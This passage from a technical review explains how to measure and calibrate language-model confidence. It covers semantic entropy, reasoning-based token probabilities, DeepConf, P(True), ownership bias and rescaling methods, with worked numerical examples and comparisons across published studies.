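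Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, note that dividing an answer's log-probability by its length amounts to assuming that long answers are no more uncertain than short ones. This is sometimes roughly true, but when a trivia question has a short answer, a long reply may itself be a sign of uncertainty, which normalisation hides. They add that the practice has had some success in experiments but has little theoretical justification.

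Relevance weighting tries to undo the dilution. A method called SAR, short for "shifting attention to relevance", removes each token in turn, uses a second model to judge how much the meaning changes, and gives more weight to the tokens that matter most. If the year in the museum sentence gets a weight of 0.8 and each of the other five tokens gets 0.04, the weighted average of the log-probabilities is:

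$$0.8\ln 0.5 + 0.2\ln 0.95 \approx -0.565$$

This gives a score of 0.57, much closer to the 0.5 that the model assigned to the year. The score now depends on which words the second model rates as important.

### Grouping answers by meaning

A model can also look unsure because it has several ways to say the same thing. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy over these three strings is 0.94. But the first two mean the same thing, so Paris has a total probability of 0.9, and the entropy over the two meanings is only 0.33. If the second answer had been "Rome", the entropy over meanings would have stayed at 0.94.

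Kuhn and colleagues call the entropy over meanings semantic entropy. If $c$ is a group of answers $s$ with the same meaning, the formulas are:

$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x), \qquad \text{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\log p(c \mid x)$$

Nobody can list every possible answer, so the method has the model answer the question several times. A much smaller model then compares the answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. It is given the question along with the answers, because "Paris" alone doesn't state anything. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 answers by hand and found that this grouping was 92.7% accurate on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA, a set of questions about given passages. Finally, the method adds up the probabilities in each group and calculates the entropy over the groups.

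(Their printed formula for estimating the entropy from a sample gives every group equal weight. Read literally, it would give 1.20 for the Paris example instead of 0.33, so anyone reimplementing the method should weight the groups by their probabilities.)

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) tested semantic entropy on five question sets, using six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. With ten samples per question, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy over length-normalised strings, so grouping answers by meaning added about 0.10. Asking the model whether its answer was true gave 0.698, and a classifier trained on the model's internal activity gave 0.687.

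The models were Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, so these figures are now mainly of historical interest. The ranking of the methods could also have changed. Farquhar and colleagues noticed that asking the model about its answer seemed to work better with larger models, and suggested it might become more competitive with very capable ones.

A version of semantic entropy that doesn't need token probabilities counts the answers in each group instead. If six of ten replies give 1912, three give 1921 and one gives 1908, the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.90. In tests, this version did about as well as the original. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from sampling and grouping, which require only the text of the answers, so in practice semantic entropy is closely related to sampling agreement.

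Grouping can fail when answers differ in their level of detail. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method counted these as different answers and flagged the model as unreliable on that question. The museum's opening date could easily cause the same problem.

Long replies have to be split into claims first, because two biographies of the same person may differ only in which facts they include. Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 gave three new answers to each question. The claim's score was the average entropy over these questions. This score had a higher AUROC than asking the model whether the claim was likely to be true.

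Even when the replies are grouped correctly, semantic entropy scores the question rather than a particular answer. In the museum example, it is 0.90 whether the user sees 1912 or 1908. The share of replies in the same group as the answer would distinguish the two, since it is 0.6 for 1912 and 0.1 for 1908.

A confidence score can do well on the usual measures without separating competing answers. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) show this with a simulation in *Calibration Is Not Enough*. They gave each imaginary question a random difficulty and used a confidence score that depended only on that difficulty. The score still had an AUROC of 0.83 and an ECE of 0.01.

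Xia and colleagues then tested ten real methods, including the probability of the answer's tokens, on 11 models, including GPT-4o. Most methods gave steady scores when only the wording of the prompt or the answer changed, but did poorly at giving different scores to answers with different meanings. Xia and colleagues had to leave out methods based on repeated sampling, such as semantic entropy, because their own measures compare several replies. Their results therefore don't show whether semantic entropy still outperforms other methods on newer models.

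### When reasoning comes before the answer

A token's probability depends on the text before it. If a model's reasoning ends with "so the museum must have opened in 1912", the model only has to copy the year into its final answer, so it will give the year a probability close to 1 even if the reasoning is wrong.

The overall probability of an answer $a$ is an average over all the reasoning $r$ that the model might have written:

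$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_{r} p(r \mid x)\,p(a \mid x, r)$$

The probabilities of the answer's tokens in a single reply give only the last factor, $p(a \mid x, r)$, for one piece of reasoning. Suppose 60% of the model's attempts lead to 1912 and 40% lead to 1921, and each ends by giving its year a probability of 0.99. Every reply looks 99% certain, although the model's overall probability for 1912 is only about 0.6. The uncertainty lies in which line of reasoning the model follows, and the answer's token probabilities don't reflect it because they are computed after that reasoning is written.

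Ackerman saw the same pattern in models that reasoned before answering multiple-choice questions. Their answers tended to have very low entropy even at a temperature of 1. Ackerman notes that the models could still have had some signal of their confidence before the final token.

Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, looked for a better score in the reasoning itself. (An abstract from ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, seems to describe the same study under the title *On Calibration of Modern Language Models*.) They gave mathematical word problems to five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. For each reply, they calculated the average token probability and the geometric mean, first for the final answer alone and then for the whole text. These are some of their ECE results:

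| Model and question set | Accuracy | Answer only, average | Whole text, average | Whole text, geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 0.824 | 0.166 | 0.053 | 0.117 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SVAMP | 0.827 | 0.169 | 0.057 | 0.170 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSMHard | 0.350 | 0.622 | 0.457 | 0.320 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking, GSM8K | 0.958 | 0.042 | 0.006 | 0.018 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking, GSMHard | 0.810 | 0.190 | 0.144 | 0.128 |
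| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, GSMHard | 0.701 | 0.298 | 0.266 | 0.256 |

For the two Qwen models, the ECE of the answer-only score is almost exactly the share of wrong answers (for example, 0.190 at 81.0% accuracy), which is what we would see if every answer had a probability of 1. The probabilities of the final tokens therefore gave almost no usable indication of uncertainty.

The average over the whole text had a lower ECE than either answer-only score in all 15 combinations of model and question set. The geometric mean over the whole text did so in 13, although Ma and colleagues state that the whole-text scores had a lower ECE in every combination.

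They attribute the improvement to small differences that add up over the reasoning. When Llama-3.1-8B worked on GSM8K, the average token probability started out about the same in right and wrong solutions, then tended to rise in the right ones and fall in the wrong ones, so the whole text does carry some information about errors.

ECE doesn't show how much, and the improvement also has a simpler explanation. A model could word most sentences in several ways, so many tokens in its reasoning have probabilities well below 1. Including these tokens lowers the average probability, which improves calibration if the score was too high. If Llama-3.1-8B was overconfident throughout, its ECEs imply that its average confidence fell from about 0.88 on GSM8K to 0.81 on GSMHard. Its accuracy fell much further, from 82% to 35%.

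The geometric mean beat the ordinary average on GSMHard for all five models. Ma and colleagues suggest this is because it responds more strongly to occasional improbable steps, which may signal a mistake. But a geometric mean is never higher than the ordinary average of the same numbers, so it would reduce overconfidence even if improbable steps were unrelated to mistakes. The geometric mean roughly tripled Llama's ECE on SVAMP, where the ordinary average was already well calibrated.

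### Looking for the weakest stretch of reasoning

Averaging confidence over thousands of tokens can hide one bad step. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeepConf, a method to find such steps when a model attempts the same problem many times and the most common answer is chosen. DeepConf drops the least confident attempts before the vote.

It scores each position $i$ in the text using the $k$ most likely tokens there:

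$$C_i = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log P_i(j)$$

A high score means that one token dominates, although the minus sign makes the score look like a measure of doubt. With $k = 3$ and probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.001, the score is 3.84, because the two unlikely tokens have very negative logarithms. With probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, the score is only 1.24. These scores can rank attempts, but they aren't probabilities, so they must be converted before they can be calibrated.

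DeepConf averages the scores over a sliding window, usually 2,048 tokens long. An attempt's confidence can be its lowest window average, the mean of the lowest 10% of its window averages, or the average score over its last 2,048 tokens. DeepConf then keeps the most confident 10% or 90% of attempts and weights their votes by confidence.

OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B scored 97.0% on the AIME 2025 mathematics contest by majority vote over 512 attempts per problem. Keeping only the 10% of attempts with the most confident endings raised the score to 99.9%, a gain of less than one problem out of 30. On HMMT 2025, another contest, the same filter raised DeepSeek-8B from 69.6% to 83.9% but lowered GPT-OSS-120B from 92.9% to 88.9%. Fu and colleagues explain that strict filtering can lower accuracy when a model is confident in wrong answers, and suggest keeping 90% of the attempts in such cases.

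DeepConf can also save computation by stopping an attempt when its confidence drops below a threshold. It sets this threshold using 16 complete attempts at the same problem. On AIME 2025, GPT-OSS-120B generated 84.7% fewer tokens with this method and reached 97.9% accuracy. The paper's abstract mentions this saving alongside the 99.9% accuracy, but the two figures come from different versions of the method.

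Better voting results leave open why the confidence score works. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, 2026) argues that the score mostly measures the length of the attempt. Mallappa had a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters attempt 500 mathematics problems 16 times each, then tested whether the score could separate right from wrong attempts at the same problem. The table gives the AUROCs for DeepConf's lowest-window score.

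| Question set | DeepConf score | Shortest attempt ranked first | DeepConf score with length removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 0.585 | 0.715 | 0.486 |
| GSM8K | 0.625 | 0.636 | 0.520 |

Ranking the attempts by length alone worked at least as well as DeepConf. After Mallappa statistically removed the part of DeepConf's score that length could predict, the rest was no better than guessing.

This happens because confidence drifts slowly over the text, so it has more chances to reach a low point when the text is longer. Within single MATH500 attempts, the lowest window's confidence fell by an average of 0.74 as Mallappa extended the text from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens. Shuffling the tokens' scores, which keeps their values but removes the slow drift, reduced the fall to 0.15.

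Low confidence doesn't always mark a mistake. Mallappa found that confidence drops sharply at words such as "Wait", where the model reconsiders its work, and recovers over about 50 tokens. The dip had the same shape in right and wrong attempts, though wrong attempts contained slightly more of these words. Yoon and colleagues' experiments suggest that such backtracking helps a model state its confidence more accurately.

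The audit doesn't prove that DeepConf's gains come from length. It used one small model, while Fu and colleagues tested models with 8 to 120 billion parameters on harder problems. Only 31 of the MATH500 problems and 96 of the GSM8K problems had both right and wrong answers to compare, and many attempts were too short to fill one window. But anyone using DeepConf should check whether keeping the shortest attempts would work as well as keeping the most confident ones.

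The audit also raises a question about the whole-text scores in Ma and colleagues' study, because average confidence was no better than chance either once Mallappa removed the effect of length. But the two studies aren't directly comparable, because Mallappa compared attempts at the same problem, while a user with one answer to each of many questions also benefits from a score that shows which questions are harder.

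### Access, cost and repeated errors

In Ackerman's tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, the chat version of GPT-5 and three older Claude models returned no log-probabilities. For the three older Claude models, Ackerman asked each multiple-choice question repeatedly and used the share of replies with each letter instead. GPT-4 also returned no probabilities when Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments, but it did by the time they published. DeepConf needs more data than most methods because it uses the probabilities of several candidate tokens at every position.

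Sampling several answers doesn't require access to token probabilities, and comparing the answers' meanings takes little additional compute. But when each answer involves long reasoning, the compute needed to generate them adds up quickly. Fu and colleagues report that raising Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 68% to 82% by majority vote took 511 extra attempts per problem and used 100 million extra tokens.

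More samples don't help detect an error that the model repeats every time. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one run to the next, which they call confabulations. For example, a model might name the correct target of the cancer drug sotorasib in one reply and a slightly different one in another. But if the model gives the same wrong date in every reply, the semantic entropy is zero.

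*Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) explains that semantic entropy measures only the uncertainty in the output of one given model. It does not measure uncertainty about the model itself, which is very hard to estimate for models with billions of parameters.

### Is the probability of a string confidence in a claim?

Many researchers treat these probabilities as the model's confidence in what it says. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, question whether this is justified. A degree of confidence, which philosophers call a credence, is about a proposition, such as that the museum opened in 1912, while a token probability is about which piece of text comes next. Some principle has to connect the two, and Keeling and Street argue that the three obvious candidates all fail.

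Suppose the prompt is "Did the museum open in 1912?", and the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.50, "Absolutely" 0.10, "No" 0.20, "Probably" 0.12, and irrelevant tokens a total of 0.08.

The simplest method is to take the probability of "Yes", 0.50, as the model's credence. But "Absolutely" is the same answer in different words, so its probability should be included too.

Adding the two gives a credence of 0.60. But the credence in the opposite claim is 0.20, so the two credences add up to only 0.80. They should add up to 1, because one of the claims must be true.

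A third principle is therefore to count only "Yes", "No" and their synonyms, which gives 0.60/0.80 = 0.75. Excluding irrelevant tokens is reasonable, but this principle also excludes "Probably", which does express an attitude to the claim. Including "Probably" doesn't obviously help, because it is unclear how to combine a 12% chance of writing it with a 60% chance of a firm yes.

Another problem is that the model may give different probabilities for two wordings of the same question, such as "Did the museum open in 1912?" and "Is it true that the museum opened in 1912?" Any rule based on just one of these prompts would be arbitrary.

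The objection also applies to sampling agreement. A user can make a model's answers agree more often by lowering the temperature or sampling only from the most likely tokens. Keeling and Street accept that sampling at the temperature used in training, with no tokens excluded, would be less arbitrary. But they argue that nobody has explained why the share of samples giving an answer should match the model's credence in that answer.

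Keeling and Street consider the evidence inconclusive on whether language models have credences, or degrees of belief. Classifiers trained on a model's internal activity can predict better than chance whether a statement is true, so the model must contain some information about truth, but this doesn't show that the information takes the form of degrees of belief.

Keeling and Street quote Lampinen and colleagues, who write that the relative probability of the top answers "can be interpreted as a kind of confidence measure". One defense of this interpretation is that the score only has to be useful, and a user can rely on a well-calibrated score whether or not the model believes anything. Keeling and Street agree that this is enough for practical purposes. But they think researchers mean more than this, because many also want models to report their confidence honestly, which requires the models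 to have some confidence to report.

The practical defence is sound for someone who only wants to catch wrong answers, but it depends on testing, because a score that works with one set of questions, one prompt and one temperature may not work with others. If rewording the question about the museum moves the score from 0.75 to 0.60, at least one of those numbers is a poor guide to whether the museum opened in 1912.

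## Asking whether an answer is true and reading the probability of the reply

Keeling and Street's objection depends on the difference between a text and the claim it expresses. Researchers can get closer to measuring a model's confidence in the claim by asking the model whether its answer is true and reading the probability of each reply. Kadavath and colleagues call the resulting score P(True).

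The model first answers the question as usual, for example with "1912". Software then gives it a second prompt that contains the question and the proposed answer, and asks whether the answer is true or false. The model doesn't have to write a reply, because the software only reads the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next token:

$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{p(\text{"True"})}{p(\text{"True"}) + p(\text{"False"})}$$

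If "True" has a probability of 0.56 and "False" has 0.14, the score is 0.56/(0.56 + 0.14) = 0.80. The remaining 0.30 belongs to other tokens, and the formula ignores it. Kadavath and colleagues instead label the two replies (A) and (B) and read the probabilities of the labels. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, adds up the probabilities of different spellings of each word, such as "True" and "TRUE", before dividing.

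### A judgement instead of a string

Token confidence measures how likely the model was to write a particular string, while P(True) is the probability it gives to "True" rather than "False" when asked whether that string is correct. The difference matters when an answer can be worded in several ways. If a model gives "1912" a probability of 0.5 and "In 1912" a probability of 0.4, neither string has high token confidence, but P(True) can be high for both. P(True) also needs no correction for answer length, because it is always calculated from a one-token reply.

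A model's P(True) scores for different answers can be inconsistent with each other. If you ask in separate prompts whether the museum opened in 1912 and whether it opened in 1921, the model can give each year a P(True) of 0.8, even though at most one can be correct. It can't give both years a probability of 0.8 as the next token, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to 1. P(True) is also still a token probability, so it can change with the wording of the true-or-false question.

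### Judging its own answers

Kadavath and colleagues tested P(True) on their pretrained models with trivia, arithmetic, school mathematics, short Python programs and passages with a missing last word. The largest model had done well at judging human-written answers, but its own answers were harder to judge. Without solved examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually close to 0.5 and poorly calibrated.

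One likely reason is that a model tends to write answers it finds plausible, so its own mistakes are the hardest for it to recognize. Consistent with this, models of every size found it easier to judge answers from smaller models. Kadavath and colleagues add that a model usually has no explicit way to tell whether it wrote the text it is given.

With 20 solved examples in the prompt, P(True) was reasonably well calibrated. The examples improved calibration more than they improved AUROC, so they mostly corrected the level of the scores. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right much more often than the model's answers in general, and the difference grew with model size. A drawback of using the examples is that someone has to find 20 answers and mark them as right or wrong.

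Kadavath and colleagues also improved self-assessment by showing the model several of its own answers. They sampled five, listed them in the prompt as "brainstormed ideas", and asked whether a particular one was true. For the question of who was the third president of the United States, their example lists Thomas Jefferson twice and three other presidents once each. The method helped considerably on short-answer tasks but less on programs and worked mathematics.

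The list shows the model rival answers to compare and how often each answer came up, which is sampling agreement in another form. If 1912 appears in four of five attempts, a model could raise its score for 1912 just by counting. Some of the gain may therefore come from the extra samples, and a user who generates five answers should check whether P(True) works better than a simple count. In Farquhar and colleagues' tests, sampling was the stronger method.

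### The "Is True" results for gpt-3.5-turbo

Tian and colleagues included a version of this method, called "Is True", in their comparison of confidence prompts. For gpt-3.5-turbo it did worse than label probability, the share of ten replies that gave the most common answer, on all three question sets. (Their AUC, unlike the AUROC, also depends on accuracy.)

| Question set | ECE, label probability | ECE, "Is True" | AUC, label probability | AUC, "Is True" |
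|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.140 | 0.164 | 0.869 | 0.826 |
| SciQ | 0.256 | 0.312 | 0.752 | 0.677 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.451 | 0.470 | 0.418 | 0.384 |

Asking for one guess and a number also beat "Is True" on both measures for every question set. But this was a weak test of P(True), because Tian and colleagues couldn't read the model's token probabilities. Instead, they sampled replies to the true-or-false question and used the share that were "True".

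Sampling loses most of the information when "True" is very likely. Suppose one answer has a P(True) of 0.98 and another has 0.90. With ten samples, the first has an 82% chance of getting ten "True" replies and the second has a 35% chance, so both will often score 1. Reading the probabilities directly would always rank the first answer higher.

The SciQ results look as if this happened on most questions. If every answer had a score of 1, the Brier score and the ECE would both equal the share of wrong answers, and the AUC would equal the share of right ones. After Tian and colleagues adjusted the scores with a temperature, which can't change a score of exactly 1, the Brier score and the ECE were both 0.309. The AUC of 0.677 is close to the 0.691 that this pattern predicts. TriviaQA fits almost as well. (The argument assumes that the ECE averages absolute gaps, although Tian and colleagues describe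 it as squared.)

The two methods also scored different answers. "Is True" scored a single sampled answer, while label probability scored the most common of ten, which is probably right more often. Part of the difference in AUC could therefore come from the accuracy of the answers. The results are a good reason not to estimate P(True) by sampling, but they are weak evidence of how well P(True) works when the probabilities are available.

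### Tests that read the probabilities

Phalod compared P(True) with two token scores on five open models with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters. The questions were multiple choice and came from ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, and from TruthfulQA. For each option, Phalod calculated both the product and the geometric mean of its token probabilities, then divided by the total over all the options. The model's answer was the option with the highest geometric mean, and P(True) judged that answer. These are the AUROCs:

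| Model | ARC, geometric mean | ARC, product | ARC, P(True) | TruthfulQA, geometric mean | TruthfulQA, product | TruthfulQA, P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.555 | 0.753 | 0.886 | 0.593 | 0.742 | 0.667 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.557 | 0.693 | 0.765 | 0.611 | 0.634 | 0.548 |
| Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.693 | 0.759 | 0.590 | 0.659 | 0.608 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.484 | 0.537 | 0.525 | 0.562 | 0.503 | 0.363 |
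| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.511 | 0.533 | 0.463 | 0.614 | 0.578 | 0.494 |

On ARC, P(True) was clearly the best at separating right answers from wrong ones for the two Qwen models and Phi-2. In selective answering with an error rate of at most 10%, Qwen2.5-7B could answer 46% of the questions when its answers were ranked by P(True), 33% with the product and only 1% with the geometric mean.

On TruthfulQA, the product did better than P(True) for every model, and it doesn't need a second prompt. TinyLlama's P(True) was lower for right answers than for wrong ones more than half the time. A model that has learned a common misconception will tend to choose it and then judge it true, which may explain why the second question helps so little. Wording also mattered more here. When Phalod asked Qwen2.5-1.5B to act as an auditor of the answer, its AUROC on TruthfulQA rose from 0.548 to 0.620.

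The comparison with the product isn't exact, because Phalod graded the product on the answers it was used to choose. Choosing answers by geometric mean may also make P(True) look better than it is, because that rule can favour an option made up of predictable words, which a model may easily recognize as wrong when asked about it directly. The results for TinyLlama and DeepSeek on ARC mean little, since both got only about 28% of the answers right, barely more than guessing among four options.

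Phalod also found cases where P(True) improved the ranking of answers but had a worse ECE or Brier score than the geometric mean, so a user shouldn't read P(True) as a percentage.

Ma and colleagues tested P(True) on mathematical problems with written reasoning, in a study that seems to be the one described in the ICML 2026 abstract *On Calibration of Modern Language Models*. The standard version put the problem and the model's whole solution in a new prompt. A second version added the true-or-false question directly after the original solution, which let the software reuse earlier computation and process 88% fewer tokens on average. The table compares the ECEs of both versions with that of the average token probability over the whole solution.

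| Model and question set | Accuracy | Whole solution | P(True), new prompt | P(True), added to solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 0.824 | 0.053 | 0.097 | 0.030 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSMHard | 0.350 | 0.457 | 0.333 | 0.465 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 0.775 | 0.124 | 0.055 | 0.092 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSMHard | 0.258 | 0.636 | 0.251 | 0.481 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, GSMHard | 0.320 | 0.588 | 0.634 | 0.608 |
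| Qwen3-8B-Thinking, GSMHard | 0.810 | 0.144 | 0.183 | 0.168 |

The standard P(True) had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than the average probability of the final answer's tokens in 12 of 15 combinations of model and question set. That average is a weak baseline, since those tokens nearly always have probabilities close to 1. The average token probability over the whole solution, which needs no extra prompt, had a lower ECE than the standard P(True) in 12 of the 15 combinations.

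For the Qwen and DeepSeek models, P(True) was nearly as overconfident as the probabilities of the final answer's tokens. The reasoning may again be the cause, since the model reads a complete argument for the answer just before judging it.

Without further adjustment, the standard P(True) usually had a worse Brier score than using the model's overall accuracy as the confidence in every answer. It was clearly better in only one of the 15 combinations, Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K (0.161 compared with 0.174). The P(True) values may still rank the answers usefully.

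### Whose answer is it?

The usual P(True) prompt presents a proposed answer without saying who wrote it. But in a chat, special markers show which text the user wrote and which the model wrote. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested whether marking an answer as the user's or the model's affects confidence.

The researchers tested six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, on four-option questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. For each question, they placed each option first in the model's own reply and then in the user's message, and each time asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct. They measured confidence by P(True), by a percentage the model stated, and by a phrase from "very low" to "very high". The table shows how much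 higher each measure was, on average, when the answer appeared as the model's own.

| Method | Confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | +0.158 | +0.098 | +0.088 |
| Stated percentage | +0.181 | +0.179 | +0.195 |
| Phrase | +0.268 | +0.261 | +0.252 |

The effect varied widely between models. For P(True), the rise in ECE ranged from 0.002 for Qwen3-4B to 0.252 for Gemma 3 4B. The effect also appeared when the models had no options to choose from, and on GSM8K and TruthfulQA. In GPT-5.2, the P(True) of an answer was 0.076 higher when the answer was presented as the model's own, and the ECE was 0.077 higher.

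Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an ownership bias. It contrasts with the better-known tendency of models to agree with users, which would make them more confident in the user's answers. But the label isn't the main cause of overconfidence. When the researchers read the probabilities of the answer letters directly, instruction tuning raised the average ECE by 0.131, and the chat format added another 0.027.

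The figures for stated percentages may partly reflect the prompt's wording. The prompt asked about "your answer" when the answer was in the model's reply, and about "the answer" when it was in the user's message. A model might give a higher number when asked about "your answer", even without the label.

The remedy is to copy the model's answer into a user message and ask about it there. This clearly improves calibration, but the evidence doesn't show that it improves discrimination. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured ECE, Brier score and average confidence. All three can fall when every score drops by the same amount, which leaves the ranking of answers unchanged.

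A calculation from their averages suggests that the change in level accounts for much of the benefit. Since one option in four is right, the four confidences should add up to 100%. For P(True), the reported figures imply that the average total fell from 198% to 135% when the answers moved to the user's message. The average confidence per option therefore fell from about 0.50 to 0.34, much closer to the correct average of 0.25. Lowering every score by 0.158 would by itself improve the Brier score by:

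$$(0.495 - 0.25)^2 - (0.337 - 0.25)^2 \approx 0.052$$

That is more than half of the 0.088 improvement. The rest could come from larger reductions in the most overconfident models, or from better discrimination. Better discrimination may play a part because one group of wrong answers had a confidence near 0 when they came from the user and up to 60% when they appeared as the model's own. Lowering those scores would improve the ranking, provided the scores of right answers didn't fall as far.

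Ma and colleagues' two versions of P(True) partly test whether models favour their own answers. One puts the solution in the user's message in a new prompt, and the other, which takes less compute, leaves it in the model's reply. If models have this bias, the second version should give higher scores. Its ECE was the same or lower in 10 of 15 combinations, which at first looks like evidence against the bias.

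But higher scores improve calibration when a model is underconfident. Llama-3.1-8B got 82% of the GSM8K problems right, so its scores in the new prompt may have been too low, in which case higher ones would have reduced the error. On GSMHard, where it got only 35% right, the other prompt was clearly worse, as expected from the bias. The Qwen and DeepSeek results fit this explanation less well, because their ECEs on GSMHard hardly changed. The two prompts also differ in other ways, including a solved example that the new prompt lacks. Moving an answer to the user's message is therefore worth trying on an overconfident model, but it could worsen the calibration of an underconfident one.

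### Using the probabilities behind a stated number

Token probabilities can also add detail to stated confidence. When a model writes "90", it may have given some probability to other numbers as well. Suppose that it gives 90 a probability of 0.6, 80 a probability of 0.3 and 50 a probability of 0.1. The probability-weighted confidence is:

$$0.6 \times 90 + 0.3 \times 80 + 0.1 \times 50 = 83$$

In general, if $p_k$ is the probability of the number $c_k$, the score is $\sum_k p_k c_k$. If other tokens received some of the probability, the $p_k$ must first be divided by their sum. The probability of a number that takes more than one token, such as "100" in some models, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

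This score can break ties, which are common because models mostly state multiples of five between 80% and 100%, as Xiong and colleagues found. If the model also writes "90" for a second answer, but with a probability of 0.9 for 90 and 0.1 for 95, the weighted confidence is 90.5 and that answer now ranks above the first. The new order will improve discrimination if the small probabilities of lower numbers reflect real doubt, but it will be noise if they reflect only a habit of varying the number.

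Weighting does less for calibration, because if nearly all the probability is on numbers that are too high, their weighted average will be too high. A fall from 90 to 83 would reduce overconfidence, but so would subtracting seven points from every answer.

### Averaging stated and token confidence

A simpler combination is the average of the model's stated confidence and its token confidence. Averaging can improve discrimination when the two scores are wrong about different answers. Suppose a right answer has a stated confidence of 0.9 and a token confidence of 0.6, one wrong answer has 0.9 and 0.4, and another has 0.7 and 0.6. Each score alone ties the right answer with one of the wrong ones, but the average is 0.75 for the right answer and 0.65 for both wrong ones.

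The two scores may be wrong in different cases, since Ackerman found that stated confidence was only loosely related to the entropy of a model's answers. But neither score will detect a misconception that the model writes with high probability and states high confidence in.

Averaging also doesn't improve the ranking if one of the scores barely varies. After a long chain of reasoning, the final answer's tokens may all have a probability close to 1. Averaging then raises a stated confidence of 0.7 to 0.85 and one of 0.9 to 0.95, which leaves the order unchanged and makes an overconfident model look even more confident.

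Even two well-calibrated scores can have a badly calibrated average. Suppose that half of a model's answers are right, and that two scores based on independent evidence both give an answer 0.8. Together they justify a confidence of:

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.8}{0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2} \approx 0.94$$

The average is still 0.8, which is too low. If both scores came from the same evidence, 0.8 would be right.

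The experiments don't establish how much either combination helps. Tian and colleagues tested stated confidence and Ma and colleagues tested token probabilities, but neither group tested the two together. The best-supported combinations instead use repeated sampling. These are Kadavath and colleagues' list of five attempts and Xiong and colleagues' vote weighted by stated confidence, although the vote failed on GSM8K. Comparing a combination of stated and token confidence with each score alone, on answers already marked right or wrong, would show whether combining them helps and can also show how much weight to give each score.

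## Correcting confidence with labelled answers

Answers marked right or wrong can be used to correct a confidence score as well as to find which score works best. If only 80% of a model's "95%" answers are right, a user can read its next "95%" as 80%. Rescaling fits one function that makes this correction for every possible value of the score and leaves the model unchanged. Developers can also use the marked answers to train the model itself.

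### Flattening, stretching and shifting a score

The usual function is temperature scaling, which Kadavath and colleagues applied to the probabilities of lettered options. For a single confidence $p$ it takes this form, where $b$ is 1 divided by the temperature:

$$\tilde p = \frac{p^b}{p^b + (1-p)^b}$$

With $b = 0.5$, a confidence of 0.95 becomes about 0.81, and 0.85 becomes about 0.70. Values of $b$ below 1 pull every score towards 0.5, and values above 1 push scores towards 0 or 1. To choose $b$, the software tries to make the actual marks $y_i$ (1 for right, 0 for wrong) as probable as possible, which means minimizing:

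$$L(b) = -\sum_i \bigl[y_i \log \tilde p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-\tilde p_i)\bigr]$$

Temperature scaling can't improve the ranking of answers. This is easiest to see from the odds, $p/(1-p)$, because the formula just raises them to the power $b$:

$$\frac{\tilde p}{1-\tilde p} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{b}$$

An answer with higher confidence has higher odds, and raising all the odds to the same power $b > 0$ preserves their order, including ties. AUROC depends only on this order, so it does not change.

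For example, toy Model A from the start gave every answer a confidence of 0.9 and was right 60% of the time. Setting $b$ to about 0.18 turns each 0.9 into 0.6, which makes Model A identical to Model B. Its ECE falls from 0.30 to 0, but its AUROC stays at 0.5.

Model C gave 0.95 to its right answers and 0.85 to its wrong ones, so its ranking was perfect. But temperature scaling can't repair its level, because a score above 0.5 always stays above 0.5. Platt scaling solves this by adding a shift $a$:

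$$\tilde p = \sigma\bigl(a + b \operatorname{logit}(p)\bigr), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

With $b = 5$ and $a = -11.7$, Model C's scores become 0.95 and 0.05. The order stays the same, but a user who sees only one answer can now tell whether to trust it.

Isotonic regression sorts the labelled answers by confidence and fits a step function in which accuracy never falls as confidence rises. Because it doesn't assume a formula, it can follow more irregular patterns, but it needs more labelled answers to avoid fitting noise. It also gives all the answers on a step the same value, and these new ties can change AUROC slightly.

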